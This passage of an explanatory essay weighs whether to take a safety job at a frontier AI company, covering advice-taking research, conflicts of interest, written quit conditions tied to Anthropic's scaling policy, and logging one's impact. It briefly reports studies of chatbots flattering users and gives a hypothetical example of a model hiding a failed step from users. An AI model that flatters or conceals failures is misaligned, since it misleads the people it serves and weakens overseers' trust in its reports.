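- Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about safety. He mostly accepts this one and goes anyway.
- The job could distort his views, through his colleagues or through his pay and equity. He had published many of his opinions before joining, and plans to keep talking to people who disagree.
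- His presence could make the company look safer than it is. He answers by listing what he disagrees with, including its past use of secret agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it.

He also worried about losing his freedom to write. Before joining, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and could otherwise publish in his own name. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

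Carlsmith is open about the danger, even though playing it down would make the decision look easier. He gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's entire future, and says there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself plays an important part. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the only viable justification for trying is that somebody else may build it anyway. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole company, and it needs the same checking as Mira's version.

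One reader thought Carlsmith's essay made a complete case against joining and then reached the opposite conclusion, and accused him of convoluted reasoning. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The first reader has a point about how strong the objections are, but Carlsmith conceded a lot to them, whereas committed people in Tetlock's experiment began to think more simply. That doesn't prove his decision was unbiased. He has doctoral-level practice at arguing with himself on paper, and a person can describe every objection fairly and still give each one too little weight.

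The essay's audience fits Lerner and Tetlock's conditions well. Many readers knew the subject and disagreed with one another, so the author couldn't please them all. But before publishing, he also showed the essay to the communications staff of his old and new employers, whose interests were easier to guess.

Its weakest point is timing. By the time it was published, he had left Open Philanthropy and was due to start at Anthropic within weeks, so a reader who found a serious mistake would have been asking him to reverse a decision. He may well have shown critics drafts or private notes earlier. He also wrote that if the move proves to be a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, which makes it a little easier for him to change his mind later.

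The estimates are also vague or missing. "Double-digit" could mean anything from 10% to 99%, and he gives no figure for how likely he is to do more good at Anthropic than elsewhere. One reader asked under what conditions he thought Anthropic should drop out of the race, since the essay says such a time might come but not how anyone would recognise it.

The largest gap in Carlsmith's written reasons is his view of the alternatives. He writes that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that this is the most likely reason he would leave, but he declines to explain his thinking about it. Readers can examine his case for Anthropic in detail but can't judge the comparison that his decision, by his own account, largely depends on. He may have had good reasons to leave it out, such as keeping other employers' information confidential. Mira could leave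 the non-profit out of anything she publishes for the same reason, but she should include it in the copy she sends her reader.

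## Getting advice from people with no stake

A critic who finds the weakest step in Mira's document may still want her to choose one job over the other. A disinterested adviser gains no money, standing or friendship from either answer. Very few people who know enough to advise her meet that standard, so before she asks anyone, she should work out what each possible adviser stands to gain.

| Adviser | What they know | What they could gain |
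|---|---|---|
| Future colleagues | How the team works and what it gets to publish | Help with their work, a higher share price, and company in a choice they made themselves |
| The company's recruiter | The terms of the offer | A filled post |
| Funders of safety work | How the non-profits compare | A good hire for a non-profit they pay for, or a return on shares they own in the company |
| Staff of safety non-profits | How much testers see of each model | A colleague, and support for their own decision to earn less |
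| Critics of the companies | Broken promises and past failures | Standing with readers and donors |
| Old friends outside the field | Mira | A friend who stays in the same city, or has more free time |

Former employees of the company are often the best-informed people who no longer need its approval. But some still own shares, and others want to justify their decision to resign.

### Independence and knowledge

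Mira's old school friend, a nurse, has almost no stake in her decision but doesn't know whether the company's lawyers hold back papers. The future colleague who does know wants her to join, so she can ask the two of them for different things. Insiders can give her facts, such as how many papers the lawyers delayed last year, which she can then check with somebody else. The nurse can read her reasons and say whether they support her conclusion, which requires no knowledge of AI.

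Outsiders sometimes have relevant experience too. One software worker who had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute warned people hoping to change an AI company from inside that speaking up had led to intimidating meetings and stalled promotions. Someone like that could tell Mira what it takes to object to a manager's plans, and would gain nothing from her decision.

She can also consult advisers whose interests point in opposite directions. Their most useful statements are the ones that go against their own interests. If the future colleague admits that publishing is slow, or a tester at the non-profit admits that four days with a model is too short to find much, she can give that more weight than if the other side had said it.

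### What averaging gains

Several opinions are usually better than one because people make different mistakes. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) measured the error in students' guesses about the calories in various foods. A single guess missed by 91 calories on average. The average of two people's guesses missed by 74, and the average of six missed by 55.

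Averaging people's guesses cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares. Suppose the company's lawyers really take ten months to approve a paper. Mira guesses four months, a future colleague six, a tester at the non-profit 11 and a former employee 15. Their guesses are wrong by four months on average, but the average of the guesses is nine months, which is wrong by only one. If she had instead asked three future colleagues, and they had said three, five and six months, the average including her own guess would be 4.5 months. That is wrong by 5.5 months, the same as the average error of the individual guesses, because all four were too low.

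### Giving advice too little weight

People who ask for advice tend not to use much of it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave others' opinions less weight than their own, which the researchers called egocentric discounting. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the research on how people use advice.

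In an experiment for *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students guessed the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's guess and could revise their own. On average they moved only 27% of the way towards it, although the other students were about as accurate as they were. Even so, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Across 129 groups in similar experiments, participants moved 39% of the way on average. Moving halfway would usually be better when both people know about the same amount.

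People know their own reasons but not the adviser's, which may partly explain why they discount advice. But they also discount plain facts that someone else has found. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Not Learning from Others*, had people in Chennai guess how many balls in an urn were red after drawing some themselves and discussing a partner's draws. Their guesses responded 54% less to the partner's draws than to their own. In a second experiment, the gap was still 41% when participants watched their partner draw. Among 4,489 people online, it was 17%. Of these, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but they too had given their partner's less weight.

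Mira's expertise could make this worse. In another of Yaniv's experiments, the students who knew more moved 33% of the way towards advice that was close to their own guess, but only 17% of the way towards advice that was far from it. If Mira does the same, she will listen least to the adviser who disagrees with her most, even though that adviser may have noticed something she missed.

When people know nothing about the adviser, though, they move further toward the advice on opinions and uncertain forecasts (55%) than on questions with a definite answer (35%). Mira's question is an uncertain one, so she may be more open to advice than the students were. It is also reasonable to discount advice from someone who actually knows less.

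### Choosing advisers who will agree

People sometimes ask for advice for reasons other than accuracy. Yaniv mentions research in which accountants sought advice partly to make their decisions easier to justify. Mira could do this without noticing by phoning the people she most enjoys talking to about the company.

Suppose she knows ten people who could advise her, and five of them favour each job. If she picked three at random, all three would favour the company only one time in 12, so their agreement would be striking. If she picks three who she already suspects will favour it, she learns almost nothing from their agreement, though it may still feel like strong support. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel describe an earlier study in which sources that agreed because they weren't independent made people more confident, while independent sources made them more accurate.

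People who trust their advisers are more likely to follow the advice without examining it closely, according to *Trust is a two way street* (2025). Mira trusts her friends at non-profits, so she should check their claims about the company as carefully as the recruiter's.

### When advisers declare their interests

A future colleague might tell Mira that he owns shares. She needs to know this, but hearing it from him can leave her worse off, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

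They had students guess the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from a metre away. Advisers who had examined the jar closely suggested a value. Some earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the results for six jars worth $18.16 on average:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
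|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but the people guessing moved only about $2.50 further from it. People generally guessed too low, so the higher advice brought their average guess near the true value. Individual guesses, however, were further off than before.

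This tendency to guess low makes the coin experiment hard to interpret, so the researchers ran another with 261 people and four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when their incentive was not disclosed and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that disclosure again reduced the earnings of the people guessing. Some advisers seem to exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Disclosure may also ease their consciences, since participants in a related study thought misleading advice was less unethical if a warning came first.

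The listener can also feel pressed to agree. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people could trust advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, yet feel more pressure to follow it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two dice games, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers won a prize only if the person picked the worse game. When these advisers recommended the worse game, 52% of people complied if they didn't know about the prize, compared with 81% if the adviser had told them about it. Those who had been told felt that refusing would imply the adviser was corrupt.

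People were better at resisting advice when they learned of the adviser's interest from someone else, made the choice in private or had time to think. Mira can arrange all three by asking a former employee what the team's staff have at stake, giving no answer during a call, and deciding at home a few days later.

Some experiments find that disclosing a conflict of interest helps the people being advised. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Mira's future colleagues probably believe what they tell her, which makes it harder for her to know how much to discount their advice.

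### Second opinions

Seeking a second opinion, the obvious remedy for a biased adviser, can change what that adviser says. In four experiments for *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015), advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. Their advice was even more biased when they knew the second opinion was poor, but less biased when it was good and easy to get. This may be because advisers feel less responsible for someone who can ask elsewhere, but worry about being exposed if the other adviser can prove them wrong.

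If Mira tells the recruiter she is "talking to a few people", he may sell the job harder. She would do better to say she will check his account of the publication rules with two people who left the team last year.

Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice from someone with a conflict of interest when they also heard from an adviser without one. They seemed to do this only when they heard both at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could easily see that adviser's bias. Mira can put two written answers side by side with each adviser's interests noted at the top, but she can't count on the bias being obvious.

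### A procedure for asking

1. List the advisers before forming a view, ideally before applying. Include someone who would gain from each answer and at least two people who would gain from neither.
2. Send them all the same page of facts about both jobs, without saying which one looks better.
3. Ask each for an estimate and two reasons, in writing, before they talk to the applicant or to one another.
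4. Before opening the replies, write down how much weight each will get. Equal weights are a sensible default, and any departure needs a written reason.
5. Have a friend work out the weighted average, then discuss the reasons with the advisers and wait a few days before deciding.

The first step helps because having an opinion already makes it harder to use other people's. Some of Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students saw the advisers' guesses before they knew which food the guesses were about. Their estimates were off by 66 calories, compared with 76 for students who knew the food and had made their own guess first. In a later experiment, students who were told the food only after making an estimate from the advice kept nearly all of this advantage. They had felt less confident than the others while the food was hidden, so their lack of confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

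Mira already leans towards the company and can't undo that. But on questions she hasn't thought about, such as how likely the non-profit is to lose its funding, she can collect other people's estimates before making her own.

The fourth step can change the decision. Mira thinks it 60% likely that she would reduce the risk more at the company. Three well-informed advisers might say 30%, 45% and 45%, which average 40%. If she weights all four opinions equally, she gets (60 + 30 + 45 + 45) ÷ 4 = 45%, which favours the non-profit. If she instead moves 39% of the way towards their average, as people typically do, she gets 60 − 0.39 × 20, or about 52%, and takes the company job. Asking more people might not help. In research cited by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, people gave the other opinions about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight.

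She can override the average, but she should be able to name something she knows that her advisers don't. She also can't use the average to settle whether contributing to the company's work is wrong in itself. If she takes the job, she could ask the same people again later. One proposal is to hold such conversations every six months.

In the experiments behind these steps, people made judgments about dates, calories and coins, with small prizes for accuracy. Nobody has published a trial of the whole procedure on people choosing a job.

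### Career advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours offers free individual career advice to people considering these jobs. Its 2024 guidance drew on three surveys of people it regarded as experts. The organization said that deciding whether to take such a job is complicated, but that some safety, security and governance jobs at frontier companies could be among the best ways to reduce the risk. It recommended avoiding most other jobs there unless the applicant greatly trusted the company's leaders.

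80,000 Hours warned that staff are mostly honest about the good their company does, but that companies end up with staff who believe in the company's decisions. Applicants should look for actions that require a company to give something up, rather than statements, and keep friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. 80,000 Hours had also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. If that happens to Mira, she should ask her advisers about the new role from scratch, because their answers were about a different job.

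One critic objected to the organisation's job board, which presented posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including some in product engineering and IT support, as chosen to help with the world's most pressing problems. The critic first complained privately to the staff, who removed one listing. Nine months later, little else had changed, so the critic went public. The main objection was that many readers wouldn't know about the companies' past conduct and would apply without any warning.

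Someone replied that it is useful to have worried people inside, even in weak positions, because they can see what is happening, influence colleagues over lunch and expose reckless behaviour. The critic agreed that this could justify the jobs, but only if staff did expose such behaviour, and doubted that they would. The disagreement is partly factual, and Mira can investigate that part by finding out what people in her prospective team did the last time they thought the company was making a serious mistake.

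An adviser at 80,000 Hours has no obvious financial interest in which offer Mira accepts. But the organisation has published a position, and may find it awkward to conclude that jobs it has promoted do harm. Mira could ask the adviser what sort of person they have told to refuse such a job, and why. She shouldn't treat a listing on its job board as a judgement about her own case.

### AI chatbots as advisers

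A chatbot has no friendships or investments that could bias its advice, and it is available at any hour. Its main weakness as an adviser is that it tends to agree with the user.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the chatbot more.

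Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar in three experiments with 3,285 people who discussed political topics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made their opinions more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was biased. These effects may be larger or smaller with newer models.

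Mira can measure the chatbot's flattery by describing both offers in two separate conversations, adding "I'm inclined to accept the company's offer" to one and "I'm inclined to refuse the company's offer" to the other. If the chatbot gives a 70% chance that she would do more good at the company in the first conversation and a 35% chance in the second, its answer mostly reflects the preference she stated. She can then ask again without mentioning a preference, or present the decision as a stranger's.

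This test won't detect a bias towards the chatbot's maker, which may be the company that wants to hire her. That company decides how to train the model and benefits if people think well of it as an employer. She can put the same question to a rival's model, but the rival may benefit if she refuses the job, and both companies may benefit if she thinks well of working on frontier AI.

A chatbot is therefore more useful for finding questions than for answering the main one. It can list what she should ask each employer or point out a gap in her reasoning, and she can check its factual claims. If the chatbot tells her that the company publishes most of its safety research, she can ask her future team how many studies it finished last year and count how many were published.

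## Writing down in advance when one would quit

Mira's advisers can judge the company only as it is when she asks them. If she takes the job, the company will change, and her idea of what is acceptable may change too. A quit condition is an event or finding that a person has written down in advance, saying they will leave if it occurs. With one, Mira can compare the company with the standard she had before she joined.

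Standards can drift because each step looks small. Suppose the company tests every new model for six weeks. Mira would object strongly if it halved that time, but she would put up with losing a fifth. After four cuts of a fifth, the tests last 6 × 0.8⁴, or about two and a half weeks. She has accepted a total cut of nearly 60% because no single cut was large enough to make her object strongly. If she had written down three weeks as her minimum before her first day, she would notice that the tests had fallen below it. Someone at the non-profit could drift in the same way, by accepting slightly less time with new models each year.

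### Why people stay on a failing course

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put in. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw had 240 business students play executives with a research budget. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. All of them then learned how that division had done and split another $20 million between the two. When the division had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9.4 million from those who had inherited the choice.

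Any need the struggling division had for more money was the same for both groups, so the extra 3.6 million probably came from a wish to justify the original decision. A 2012 meta-analysis of decades of this research, by Sleesman and colleagues, found that people escalate more when they made the first decision themselves and when they have already put in more time or money. Both conditions would apply to Mira after two years at the company.

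Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to reduce people's commitment to a failing course of action, using business students who had to make a marketing decision. It helped to make failure less threatening and to judge the students on how they decided rather than on the results. It also helped to have them set a minimum target in advance and agree to change course if they missed it. This last method is close to a quit condition, although giving up on a product in a classroom exercise is much easier than giving up a job.

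### Planning the response

A quit condition is an if-then plan, in which people decide beforehand what they will do if a particular thing happens. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of such plans and found that the plans helped people achieve their goals, with an effect size of 0.65. A meta-analysis of 642 tests by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated to carry them out.

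That is a problem for Mira. Most people in this research were planning to do something they wanted to do, such as exercise more, but she may no longer want to leave by the time the company crosses one of her lines.

Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) studied how people abandon a failing strategy, which is closer to her situation. Students who had planned to switch strategies if they got disappointing feedback were more likely to switch than students who had only resolved to use the best strategy. In another experiment, students who planned to switch did so even if their results had recently improved, while students who planned to stop and think about how things had been going took the improvement into account.

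Both kinds of plan could be useful to Mira. A plan to resign makes it harder for her to talk herself out of leaving, but a plan to reconsider lets her use what she has learned since. In an online discussion of these jobs, someone suggested setting yellow lines, at which a person seriously reconsiders, and red lines, at which they leave. Nobody has published a trial of either kind of plan on people deciding whether to quit a job, and the students lost nothing by changing strategy.

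### The parts of a working condition

A condition that Mira can't easily reinterpret later has five parts:

- An event that somebody could observe, such as a date, a number or a published decision.
- A person who judges whether it has happened, preferably not Mira herself.
- A date for reviewing it, so that she doesn't have to notice a gradual change unprompted.
- An action, with a deadline.
- Someone who holds a copy and will ask about it.

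Mira's first attempt reads "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless", "I'll leave if they stop me publishing" and "I'll leave if I'm not really doing safety work any more". Whatever happened, she could deny that any of these had come true. She rewrites them:

> If the company releases a major new model after less than three weeks of safety testing, I will ask the head of safety for the reason, in writing, within a week. If it happens again, I will give notice within a month. Anna, who left the team last year, will decide from the company's published reports whether it has happened. If the legal department holds back a finished paper of mine for six months, I will ask for a final decision within 30 days. If the answer is no, and the paper describes a safety problem in a model on sale, I will give notice within a month. My co-author will decide whether the paper was finished. If product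 work takes more than 30% of my hours over three months, I will ask my manager to reduce it. If it is still above 30% three months later, I will apply for other jobs that week and leave within six months. A colleague will add up the hours. Tom has a copy of this page and will ask me about it every 1 March and 1 September.

Tom, the old school friend who works as a nurse, only has to ask whether Anna has reached a verdict. Anna can use only published reports because Mira can't tell an outsider about unreleased models. If an event is confidential, someone inside the company has to judge it, and that person may have the same motives for staying as Mira.

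If Mira refuses the job, she can also write down a condition for reconsidering. For example, if in two years the non-profit still gets less than a week with each new model, she will ask the company whether it has a similar job open. Without such a condition, she could stay at the non-profit out of the same reluctance to admit a mistake.

### An Anthropic employee's list

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, joined the company in 2021. Replying to an essay critical of Anthropic in 2025, he wrote that he would quit if it crossed any of his written lines. A reader asked what they were. He had written some before joining and others when a topic came up later, and he wasn't comfortable publishing the full list, but he gave four examples. He would leave if:

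- He thought Anthropic was bad for the world on balance.
- The company abolished its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint most of the board, without a good replacement.
- There was a severe or wilful violation of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks, or it misled the public about the policy.
- He lost trust in the integrity of its leaders.

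He called some of his lines "hard", meaning he would leave if a particular event happened, and others "soft", meaning they depended on his best judgement. He didn't say which of the four examples were hard and which were soft. The one about the trust looks the hardest, though somebody would still have to decide whether a replacement was good. Carlsmith's condition about his public writing is a soft line too.

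In some of the lines, he also sets out how he will make the judgement. In particular, he won't count his pay or pledged donations as reasons to avoid leaving or speaking out. This rules out in advance the tempting argument that one more year at the company would pay for a great deal of good elsewhere. The money could still influence what he believes about the company.

Readers soon found gaps in the wording. One asked whether misleading the public also had to be "severe or willful" to count. The same reader thought the trust had little influence in practice. Hatfield-Dodds answered that the trustees' right to appoint most of the board was real, that the company consulted them about policy changes, and that they received safety reports before it released a model. The reader accepted that the trustees had the legal power but doubted they were using it.

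It is much harder to tell that a trust has stopped mattering than that a company has abolished it. Anthropic's trust has gained powers on paper. According to the company's record of changes to the policy, since 29 April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

### Whether the 2026 revision crossed a line

Hatfield-Dodds's third condition became contentious when Anthropic rewrote the policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company couldn't keep up with its safety procedures. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* said the company was keeping its commitment not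 to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protections. The policy now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, including some safeguards that Anthropic had previously set for itself. Anthropic also promises regular risk reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

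A reader asked Hatfield-Dodds why this revision wasn't a wilful violation. The reader argued that following the proper procedure for changing the policy meant little if Anthropic was always going to change it once it became too burdensome. The reader also asked what the condition would cover that his more general ones didn't, if it didn't cover this revision.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that updating a policy and violating it are completely different actions. He gave examples of what he would consider serious or wilful violations:

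- Going ahead with a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from other companies' models, without approval from the board and the trust.
- Breaking the policy's commitments on pausing and safety measures for when Anthropic is in the lead.
- Knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report.
- Removing too much from the reports it gives outside reviewers.
- Retaliating against someone who reports that the company isn't complying.

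He also denied that cost was the reason for the change. He thought following the old version would not have led to good outcomes, because governments had done less than he hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. A bad revision could have made him conclude that Anthropic was harmful or that its leaders lacked integrity, but this one did not.

Another reader focused on the words about misleading the public and guessed that most people had understood the policy as a promise not to release dangerous systems, rather than one the company could withdraw by announcing a change. The reader added that Anthropic could easily have corrected them. Hatfield-Dodds therefore had to accept that the company had met his condition, show that the public had understood the policy correctly, or explain why the company wasn't obliged to keep such a promise, the reader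 argued.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Holden Karnofsky, who defends the revision. He helped devise this type of policy and later worked on it at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He said that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal, and that METR's original proposal had suggested escape clauses in case competitors rushed ahead.

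A critic replied under the post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. They had disputed that Anthropic ever promised not to push AI capabilities forward, but said he should hold it to this explicit commitment. He quoted Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher whose estimate of extinction risk Benton reported. Hubinger answered that he had said only that the text made the conditions for a pause clear, which it did, and not that the text would never change. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised to have seen so few specific examples. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

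Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument about "violation", because the policy had always allowed for revisions, but what Karnofsky conceded favors the critics on "misleading". Even so, it is unclear whether the condition covers only deliberate deception or also leaving a convenient misunderstanding uncorrected. Someone could honestly choose either reading, depending on whether they wanted him to stay or leave.

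His condition was also weak because it referred to a document that his employer could rewrite, so when the policy changed, the condition changed too. His examples of violations are much more precise, but he gave them after the revision, and several refer to provisions of the new version. To avoid this weakness, Mira should copy out the promise she is relying on, with its date, and write "if the company withdraws or weakens this sentence, even by its proper procedure". If she later decides that the company was right to change it, she will be overriding her condition and will have to explain why to Tom.

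She also needs a rule for changing her conditions. She could agree to send Tom any change with her reasons, wait three months before it takes effect, and change nothing while Anna is considering whether an event has happened. Tom should keep the old versions.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

However carefully Mira words her conditions, the company could do something terrible that they don't cover. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from before the revision, Karnofsky was asked how capable AI would have to become before Anthropic halted development. He declined to set a threshold for a similar reason. Speaking for himself, he described when he would pause if he ran such a company, not when he would quit his job. It would depend on the protections in place, on whether the AI seemed to want to do harm, and on whether a pause would persuade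 anyone else to act. But he was definite that if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of it.

Karnofsky also advised against trusting a company because of any single promise. He would show a recruit about 20 things Anthropic had done and ask them to consider the whole record. This is a sensible way to form an opinion, but an overall judgement can drift, since an employee can always give more weight to whatever went well. Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, because he is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei.

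Conditions about how dangerous the models are can also fail because the evidence may stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of people misusing its models to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. An employee who had promised to leave "once the models are dangerous" would have spent those months unsure whether the condition had been met. *Smokey, this is not Nam* argues that AI systems have already crossed most of the red lines people commonly mention. Mira will find it easier to judge what the company does, such as how long it tests a model, than how dangerous the model is.

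Having several conditions for quitting helps catch reckless companies, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose that within two years a reckless company has a 60% chance of crossing each of Mira's lines, and a careful company has a 10% chance. With one line, she would miss 40% of reckless companies. With three, she would miss only about 6% (0.4³) if the crossings are independent, but 27% of careful companies (1 − 0.9³) would also cross at least one. This is why, under her first condition, she asks for an explanation the first time and resigns only if it happens again.

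### Leaving at a bad moment

A rigid condition could also make Mira resign just when she would be most useful inside the company, for example as the only person on a release committee who wants a delay. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* pointed out that employees who resign lose all their bargaining power with their employer. Someone else in that discussion thought few would resign anyway, because they would lose their unvested stock options.

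A drastic consequence can distort someone's judgement of whether the event that triggers it has happened. Karnofsky expected this to happen to Anthropic's risk reports under the old policy. He thought staff would constantly have had to argue that their systems were below a threshold, or their safeguards good enough, to avoid consequences they believed would be terrible for the company and the world. If Mira's only choices are to carry on as before or quit, she will feel the same pressure to decide that the event hasn't happened.

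Anthropic's written commitments did change its behavior when they were demanding but achievable. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that soon after the company adopted the policy, its security team said it couldn't comply without more staff, and got them. He also credits the policy with making the models harder to misuse. The company gave up its commitment to pause, which would have required the largest sacrifice. For the same reason, Mira will probably keep her promise to write to the head of safety and is most likely to revise her promise to resign.

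She can make resigning easier by asking the non-profit now whether it would consider her again. She could also give herself an escape clause that lets her postpone giving notice once, for 60 days, provided she first tells Tom what she expects to achieve by staying. If she hasn't achieved it by then, she leaves. Under METR's original proposal, a company that used its escape clause was similarly supposed to say so openly.

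### A statement or a conversation every six months

In 2026, after meeting an Anthropic researcher at a house party, Lovkush, who writes about AI safety online, proposed a looser arrangement in which researchers at frontier companies would publicly state what would make them leave. The researcher, who worked on making the models more capable, thought this would become a checkbox exercise, with people copying a standard statement that had no consequences.

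Lovkush then suggested that every six months, employees could post that they had reflected on the risks and benefits of their job and had decided to stay or leave. People could copy this as well, but Lovkush thought most would be reluctant to say they had reflected if they hadn't. By contrast, someone might sincerely post a list of red lines and later change their mind.

As they talked, the idea became a private conversation every six months to help the researcher explore their views. The researcher worried that it would feel like an inquisition, so Lovkush offered to talk one to one, on the researcher's terms, and to let them stop at any time. According to Lovkush, the researcher had no good reason left to refuse, and part of them believed they shouldn't work at Anthropic. A party conversation that Lovkush admits to remembering poorly is weak evidence for those conclusions. They parted without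 exchanging contact details, and Lovkush doubted that the conversations would happen.

Lovkush still thinks that employees who fear a catastrophe have a duty to tell the public regularly what their red lines are, and cites the reception of Alex Turner's post about leaving Google DeepMind as a sign that such statements are valuable. But a public statement could make it harder to leave, because people tend to defend a view once they have committed to it, as they did in Tetlock and colleagues' experiment. An employee who announces twice a year that they have decided to stay renews their commitment to that decision each time.

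A private conversation avoids this, though outsiders can't tell how seriously the employee took it. Mira could talk to Tom in private and tell others only that she does. In March and September he would go through her conditions one by one, then ask whether the company has done anything since their last conversation that she would have included if she had thought of it.

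## Keeping a record of what one has changed from inside

Mira's quit conditions cover what the company does, but they don't show whether she is achieving what she went there for, a say in how the company uses its models. After a year she can compare that hope with what happened.

An employee's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with her in the job and what would have happened with the company's likely second choice, which she never sees. If the company delays a release after she objects, she can't observe whether the runner-up would have objected too. Keeping a log won't settle that, but it can make it harder for her to skew her guess, because she writes down the other explanations before she knows which of them will suit her.

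Credit is also hard to divide. Suppose three researchers object to a release and the company delays it. If the company would have ignored any two of them, each can truthfully say the delay depended on them, so one delay may be counted three times. If one objection would have been enough, the delay didn't depend on any single researcher, although it did depend on the three together.

### How to keep the log

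1. Before starting, write five to ten forecasts for the first year, each with a probability and a result that somebody else could confirm. At least two should describe results that would count against the job.
2. Write a paragraph describing the likely replacement, and use it for every later entry.
3. Within a week of trying to change something, write a dated entry on the attempt, the result, the other people pushing for it, and what the replacement would probably have done.
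4. Log work that made the models more capable in the same way.
5. After a year, score the forecasts and estimate the difference made in each entry.

Mira's first forecast is a 40% chance that she will change a release decision within a year. Anna, who used to work on the team, tells her that its 30 researchers changed two release decisions in three years. Even if five people deserve credit for each change, that is ten successes in 90 researcher-years, or about 11% a year for each person. Mira sticks to 40% because she will be running the release tests herself.

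One of her entries reads:

> 12 May. I asked the head of safety to hold the new model back for two weeks, because it had hidden a failed step from the user in 3 of 40 runs. He released it on time and added a warning to the documentation. Two colleagues had already asked for the warning. The runner-up for my job would have reported the fault too, but I doubt they would have asked for a delay.

She keeps entries like this on the company's own systems, since they are confidential, and gives Tom only the forecasts.

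### Mira's first year

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and results, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Forecast for the first year | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will change a release decision | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| I will publish a paper | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| The company will adopt one of my safety tests | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
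| Product work will take less than 20% of my hours | 90% | No | 0.81 |
| My work will make a model on sale more capable | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |

Her score is 1.86 ÷ 5, or about 0.37. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything would have earned her 0.25. (The forecasting tournament on accountability used a scale twice as long, so its 0.28 would be 0.14 here.)

If she had logged only the first three forecasts, which are about the good she hoped to do, she would have scored a respectable 0.14. Most of her error came from the two forecasts about product work and capabilities. She may have been unlucky, but if her probabilities had been right, the chance of missing both would have been at most one in ten.

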